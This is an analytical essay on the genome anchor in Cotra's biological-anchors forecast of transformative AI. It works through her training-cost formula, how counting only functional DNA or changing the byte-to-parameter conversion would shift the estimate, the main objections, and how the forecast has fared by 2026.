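One of the best-known forecasts of AI progress uses the size of the human genome in bytes as an input. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) used biological quantities as guides, or anchors, to estimate how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI model, meaning one whose copies would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The table lists her six hypotheses, with her median estimate of the training computation in FLOP (arithmetic operations) and the probability she gave each. She assigned the remaining 10 percent to the possibility that all six are too low.

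| Hypothesis | What sets the training cost | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | the computation one brain does by age 32, scaled up | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | a network that does as much computation as a brain, with feedback after seconds or minutes | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | a model with one parameter per byte of the genome | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | as above, with feedback after hours or days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
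| Neural network, long horizon | as above, with feedback after months or years | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | the computation all animal brains have done since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

Under the genome anchor, the model does about 10¹⁶ FLOP per subjective second, the time it needs to take in as much data as a person does in one second. This rate is ten times Cotra's central estimate for the brain, because she expected human designs to be somewhat less efficient than natural ones. The model has about 750 million parameters, one for each byte of the genome. Its effective horizon length, the experience needed to tell whether a change to the model helped, is between 1 and 32 subjective years.

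The horizon is long because the hypothesis treats training as a search like evolution's. The research group Epoch AI points out in its summary of the report that evolution gets little feedback on any particular genome. An animal has to grow up and reproduce before there is feedback on whether its genes were good.

Cotra took the figure of 750 megabytes for the whole genome from Wikipedia, and her discussion of the genome anchor mentions neither junk DNA nor compression. The number seemed to her "not very uncertain", though she said she hadn't dug into the question. In a footnote she wrote that a more careful version would consider what fraction of the genome matters for brain development. She let the parameter count vary by a factor of about 1,000 in either direction, to allow for the difference between human and natural designs. The resulting range, from 750,000 to 750 billion, includes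 every estimate of functional information discussed so far.

### Which median belongs to the anchor

Cotra's median for the genome anchor is 3 × 10³³ FLOP, assuming 2020 algorithms. She reduced the probability of very low compute requirements, reasoning that companies would already have trained such models, but this removed less than 5 percent of the genome anchor's distribution. In the last stage of the forecast, algorithmic progress halves the requirement every three years, until it reaches about 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP in 2100.

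Epoch AI and the blogger Scott Alexander, in his 2022 review *Biological Anchors*, both give a lower median of about 10³³, which doesn't match any of these stages. It may be rounded, or it may come from another draft, since Epoch AI's summary also gives different medians for the short-horizon and long-horizon networks. When Cotra released the report, in *Draft report on AI timelines*, she warned that its quantitative estimates were still "very much in flux".

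### The cost formula

Cotra's formula for the cost of training is

FLOP = F × H × 1,700 × N^0.8

where F is the FLOP per subjective second, H is the horizon length in subjective seconds and N is the number of parameters. The part 1,700 × N^0.8 is the number of data points, each of which lasts for one horizon.

Both constants, 1,700 and 0.8, appear in Cotra's worked example of a model that learns new video games. The printed formula has 10¹¹, the model's FLOP per subjective second, where the parameter count should be. That would give 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, but the printed total is 2 × 10²⁵. The total fits a parameter count about 30 times smaller, and elsewhere in her report Cotra assumes that a neural network has about 30 times fewer parameters than FLOP per subjective second. So the error is in the printed formula, and her result is consistent with both constants.

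With 750 million parameters, the formula gives 21 billion data points, or about 29 per parameter. If each data point lasts five subjective years, the model needs over 100 billion years of experience. A single data point takes 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than ten times what DeepMind used to train AlphaStar, a StarCraft-playing program whose training run was the largest of 2019.

The total is about 3.4 × 10³⁴ FLOP, ten times Cotra's median. She combined probability distributions, whereas this calculation multiplies single central values. The same method also gives results 2 to 20 times her medians for the neural-network hypotheses. This discrepancy doesn't alter the effect of changing the genome's size, which depends only on a ratio in which the other inputs cancel.

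### What a smaller genome changes

If nothing but the parameter count changes, the training cost falls by a factor of

(750 million ÷ N)^0.8

The next table applies this to three smaller byte counts. The last column converts the savings into time, using a growth rate from Alexander's retrospective on the forecast, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (February 2026). According to the estimates it cites, effective compute grows 10.7-fold a year, because each year developers use 3.6 times as much computation and better algorithms make it 3 times as productive.

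| Bytes counted | Parameters | Cost falls by | New median | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth of the genome, at 2 bits per base | 75 million | 6 times | 5 × 10³² | 9 months |
| The bases Zoonomia could identify individually, at 2 bits per base | 25 million | 15 times | 2 × 10³² | 14 months |
| Gulko and Siepel's 13 megabits | 1.6 million | 137 times | 2 × 10³¹ | 25 months |

The bottom row is only a stress test, since its 13 megabits aren't an estimate of functional information. A byte count almost 500 times smaller moves the forecast date only about two years earlier.

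One reason is that the genome anchor's processing rate is based on the brain's. An ordinary neural network with a thirtieth of the parameters also does about a thirtieth of the arithmetic per step, so under Cotra's formula its training compute would fall by a factor of about 450. A model built on the genome anchor does 10¹⁶ FLOP per subjective second however few parameters it has, so having fewer parameters reduces only the number of data points.

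The exponent also weakens the effect because it is below 1, which means a smaller model needs more data per parameter: 29 data points at 750 million parameters, 56 at 25 million and 98 at 1.6 million. Later results on language models suggested that data should grow in proportion to the parameter count. With an exponent of 1, the three reductions in the table would be 10-fold, 30-fold and about 470-fold, and the largest would be worth about two and a half years.

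Horizon length affects training compute far more than genome size does. Compute is proportional to the horizon, so the genome anchor's range of 1 to 32 years changes it by a factor of 32, twice the effect of going from 750 to 25 MB. Across all her hypotheses, Cotra considered horizons from one second to a billion seconds. Replacing a five-year horizon with one of nine hours, the middle of her medium range, would reduce training compute by a factor of about 5,000. Matching that reduction by shrinking the genome would require cutting it from 750 MB to about 18,000 bytes.

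The genome anchor also has only a tenth of the weight in Cotra's forecast. Dividing its compute estimate by 15 lowers the weighted geometric average of all her hypotheses by a factor of about 1.3. Proof that ENCODE's 80 percent figure was right, or that it was ten times too high, would hardly change her overall result.

### Why one byte should equal one parameter

The byte is a biologically arbitrary unit for DNA. It holds four bases because computer designers settled on eight bits, whereas cells read coding DNA three bases at a time. Several other conversions are at least as reasonable.

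- Developers often store a parameter in two or four bytes. At four bytes each, 750 MB would hold 188 million parameters, and the training cost would be 3 times lower.
- In experiments that trained language models on invented biographies, the models could store about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter. At that rate the genome would correspond to 3 billion parameters, exactly one per base, and the cost would be 3 times higher.
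- At one parameter per bit, there would be 6 billion parameters, and the cost would be 5 times higher. *Biological Anchors* describes the hypothesis this way, as treating a bit of the genome as a parameter, but then gives 750 million, which is the number of bytes.

The highest of these costs is 16 times the lowest, so the choice of conversion matters about as much as whether one counts the whole genome or 25 MB of it. The two corrections can partly cancel. If the genome has 32 MB of functional information and a parameter stores 2 bits, the model has 128 million parameters, and the cost falls only by a factor of 4.

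Whether the genome corresponds to a model's parameters is also debatable. Most of what an adult knows is in the connections between neurons, which change with experience, and the brain has between 100 trillion and a quadrillion of them. The genome specifies how the brain grows, what drives it and how it learns. In machine learning, researchers do that job when they write the training code and choose the network's size and structure. On this analogy, the amount of functional information in the genome is some evidence of how much code a learning system needs, but it gives no reason to expect the trained model to be small.

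The genome anchor makes sense only if one thinks of evolution as an outer training loop that trains the genome, with each lifetime as a single test. The number of tests needed then depended on how much of the genome's sequence had to be right. Functional information is a fair measure of that, but raw genome size is not, because it also counts sequence that selection did not have to specify, such as dead transposons.

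### The brain's share

If the anchor is about brains, one might also leave out the DNA that builds other organs, such as livers and kidneys. Eliezer Yudkowsky made a quick estimate of what would remain in a conversation with Alexander about how people acquire morals. He started from 750 MB, supposed that 90 percent is junk and that a tenth of the remainder is for wiring the brain, and arrived at 7.5 MB. He used the figure to argue that any innate mental ability, such as a talent for spotting cheats, has to fit into 7.5 MB, while an adult brain contains far more information. He did not intend it as part of a forecast.

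If the genome anchor used 7.5 million parameters instead of 750 million, training would take one-fortieth as much compute. At the current growth rate, effective compute increases 40-fold in about 19 months.

The first step of Yudkowsky's estimate agrees well with the constraint estimates, though 75 MB is the most information that many bases can hold. The second step is a guess, and the answer depends on how one defines the brain's share.

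Surveys of gene activity show that roughly four fifths of the 20,000 protein-coding genes are active somewhere in the brain, but only about one eighth of the 20,000 are markedly more active there than in other tissues. If functional DNA divided in the same proportions, the brain's share of 75 MB would be 60 MB counting everything it uses, or about 9 MB counting only what it uses markedly more than other organs do. Yudkowsky's estimate of a tenth is close to the narrower share. Under Cotra's formula, training would take about 4 times as much compute with the broader share as with the narrower one.

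Gene counts are a crude test, though, because a gene can be active in a neuron without the neuron needing it, and most constrained DNA is outside the genes. A gene that works in both the liver and the brain may have a separate enhancer for each, so regulatory DNA could be much more organ-specific than genes are.

A forecaster has some reason to prefer a narrow definition. Every neuron needs ribosomes, but an AI developer doesn't have to train a model to build them, because the chips and the power supply do the equivalent work. But leaving out every gene the brain shares with other organs would go too far. Some of the proteins that steer growing nerve fibres also help shape other organs, and without them the brain would be wired wrongly. The best answer is probably between 9 and 60 MB.

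### The case for the anchor

Cotra's motivating idea is that evolution searched through small genomes that code for large brains, a much smaller space than that of all possible large brains, and that human researchers may be able to do something similar. Under the long-horizon neural-network hypothesis, a model needs 300 trillion parameters, and each one adds to the amount of year-long experience required. If the genome is a guide, a few hundred million parameters are enough.

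Cotra considered two versions of the hypothesis. In one, researchers quickly invent an architecture with about 750 million parameters that unfolds into a brain-sized computation. She was quite sceptical of this. Such a model would do 13 million FLOP per parameter per subjective second, compared with 0.1 to 1,000 for the neural networks she considered. If such compact designs were easy to find, she argued, researchers would already be using them to save money. Even if someone found one, the usual method of training by small adjustments might not work on it.

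Correcting the genome's size to a lower byte count makes this version less plausible, though it would reduce the compute needed to train the model if such a model can exist. With 25 million parameters, the model would have to do 400 million FLOP per parameter per subjective second, which is even further from anything researchers know how to build.

In the version that Cotra found more convincing, researchers train an ordinary large network, and the genome is used only to estimate how much of the training needs long horizons. A model might learn language, vision and most other skills from quick feedback, and need years-long episodes only for a small core of abilities, such as learning a new profession efficiently. The size of the genome serves as a guess at the size of that core. This version doesn't require a strange architecture, and functional information is clearly the right quantity for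 it, because junk DNA can't encode abilities.

Cotra still doubted the genome anchor because it seemed to predict that models would already be good at learning new skills. Mice and humans have genomes of about the same size, so the anchor also gives a mouse 750 million parameters. She assumed a model with a tenth of a mouse brain's processing rate, an hour of experience per data point and one data point per parameter. Training it to learn new video games as fast as a person would have cost between $2 million and $3 million in 2020. Several companies could have afforded that, but no such model existed.

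That argument is weaker than it looks, because Cotra's own formula requires 29 data points per parameter, which raises the price to about $77 million. Nobody was spending that much on video games at the time. But if a mouse has 25 MB of functional information, the price falls back to $5 million. Correcting the anchor for junk DNA therefore lowers its predicted cost but also strengthens Cotra's evidence against it.

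### Objections from the genome's size

Alexander found the genome anchor in many ways even crazier than the evolution anchor. He pointed out in *Biological Anchors* that the Japanese canopy plant has a genome fifty times larger than ours. By Cotra's formula, a model anchored to that plant's genome would take 23 times as much compute to train as one anchored to ours, if both ran at the same speed.

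The plant is a good reason not to use raw genome size, but it is only a weak objection to using functional information, since nobody has shown that a plant with fifty times our DNA has fifty times as many constrained bases. The mouse is a bigger problem for the anchor. Its genome is about as large as ours, and nothing in the constraint estimates suggests that humans have many times more functional DNA. The byte count therefore hardly reflects whatever makes people better than mice at mathematics, and in Cotra's model the whole difference has to come from the processing rate and the horizon.

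Alexander also objected that most of the genome codes for things such as the proteins that stabilise a kidney tubule, which should have no bearing on intelligence. In fact only about 1 percent of the genome codes for protein, but his objection applies to much of the functional part. He imagined Cotra replying that such errors are only a few orders of magnitude each and probably even out. But removing junk, allowing for bases that can vary and leaving out other organs all lower the byte count, so those errors don't even out. Only the conversion from bytes to parameters could raise the final estimate.

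He also objects that a short program that builds a brain can't be judged until it has run long enough to grow the brain. Evolution had time for that, but AI developers probably don't.

Yudkowsky rejected the whole method. According to *Biological Anchors*, he compared it to predicting that AI will arrive when computers can draw 20 watts, because a brain uses that much. He argued that we don't know how the brain uses its computation or how a future AI will use its own, and that "an unknown key does not open an unknown lock". Holden Karnofsky, then the head of Open Philanthropy, replied that he would be interested in a forecast based on power if AI performance improved steadily with power use, and if AI had begun to match insects at about the power that insects use. He thought computation came close to meeting that standard. Genome size doesn't meet it, because insects, mice and people differ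 enormously in ability without corresponding differences in genome size.

Yudkowsky gave Alexander a more specific reason for doubt. Selection acts on random mutations, and even a beneficial one can take hundreds or thousands of generations to spread. Gradient descent, the usual way to train a neural network, adjusts all the parameters at each step in a direction calculated from the errors. Even if someone measured the genome's information perfectly, there would be little reason to expect the two processes to need the same number of trials per unit of information.

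### How the forecast has fared

Cotra's overall forecast gave a 10 percent chance of transformative AI by 2031 and a 50 percent chance by 2052. By 2022 she had moved her own median to 2040. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander judged that a date in the 2050s no longer seemed plausible but that most of the model had held up. AI did improve mainly because developers used more computation, and Cotra was nearly right about how fast spending would grow and chip prices would fall.

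Her largest error was in algorithmic progress. She expected algorithms to become about 30 percent more efficient each year, based mainly on a single paper about image recognition, but they became about 200 percent more efficient each year. Because of this and some smaller errors in the same direction, her assumptions implied that effective compute would grow 3.6-fold a year, when it actually grew 10.7-fold. When John Crox put the newer figures into a later version of the model by Tom Davidson, its estimate for human-level AI moved to 2030.

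Alexander also thought that the horizons hadn't matched any of Cotra's three categories. By early 2026, AI could do many tasks that take people hours, and agents now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. He doubted that transformative AI would need a horizon of years, since most human projects are shorter than that or can be split up. Progress on day-long tasks without years-long training episodes counts against the genome anchor's assumption of 1 to 32 years, although the length of task a model can complete isn't the same as the amount of experience needed to train it.

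In a rough extrapolation, the genome's size matters much less than the growth rate of effective compute. GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, took about 10²³ FLOP to train. If effective compute keeps growing 10.7-fold a year from that level, it will reach the genome anchor's 3 × 10³³ FLOP in 2030. If the anchor assumed 25 million parameters instead of 750 million, the date would be 2029. At the 3.6-fold annual growth that Cotra's assumptions implied, the dates would be about 2039 and 2037.
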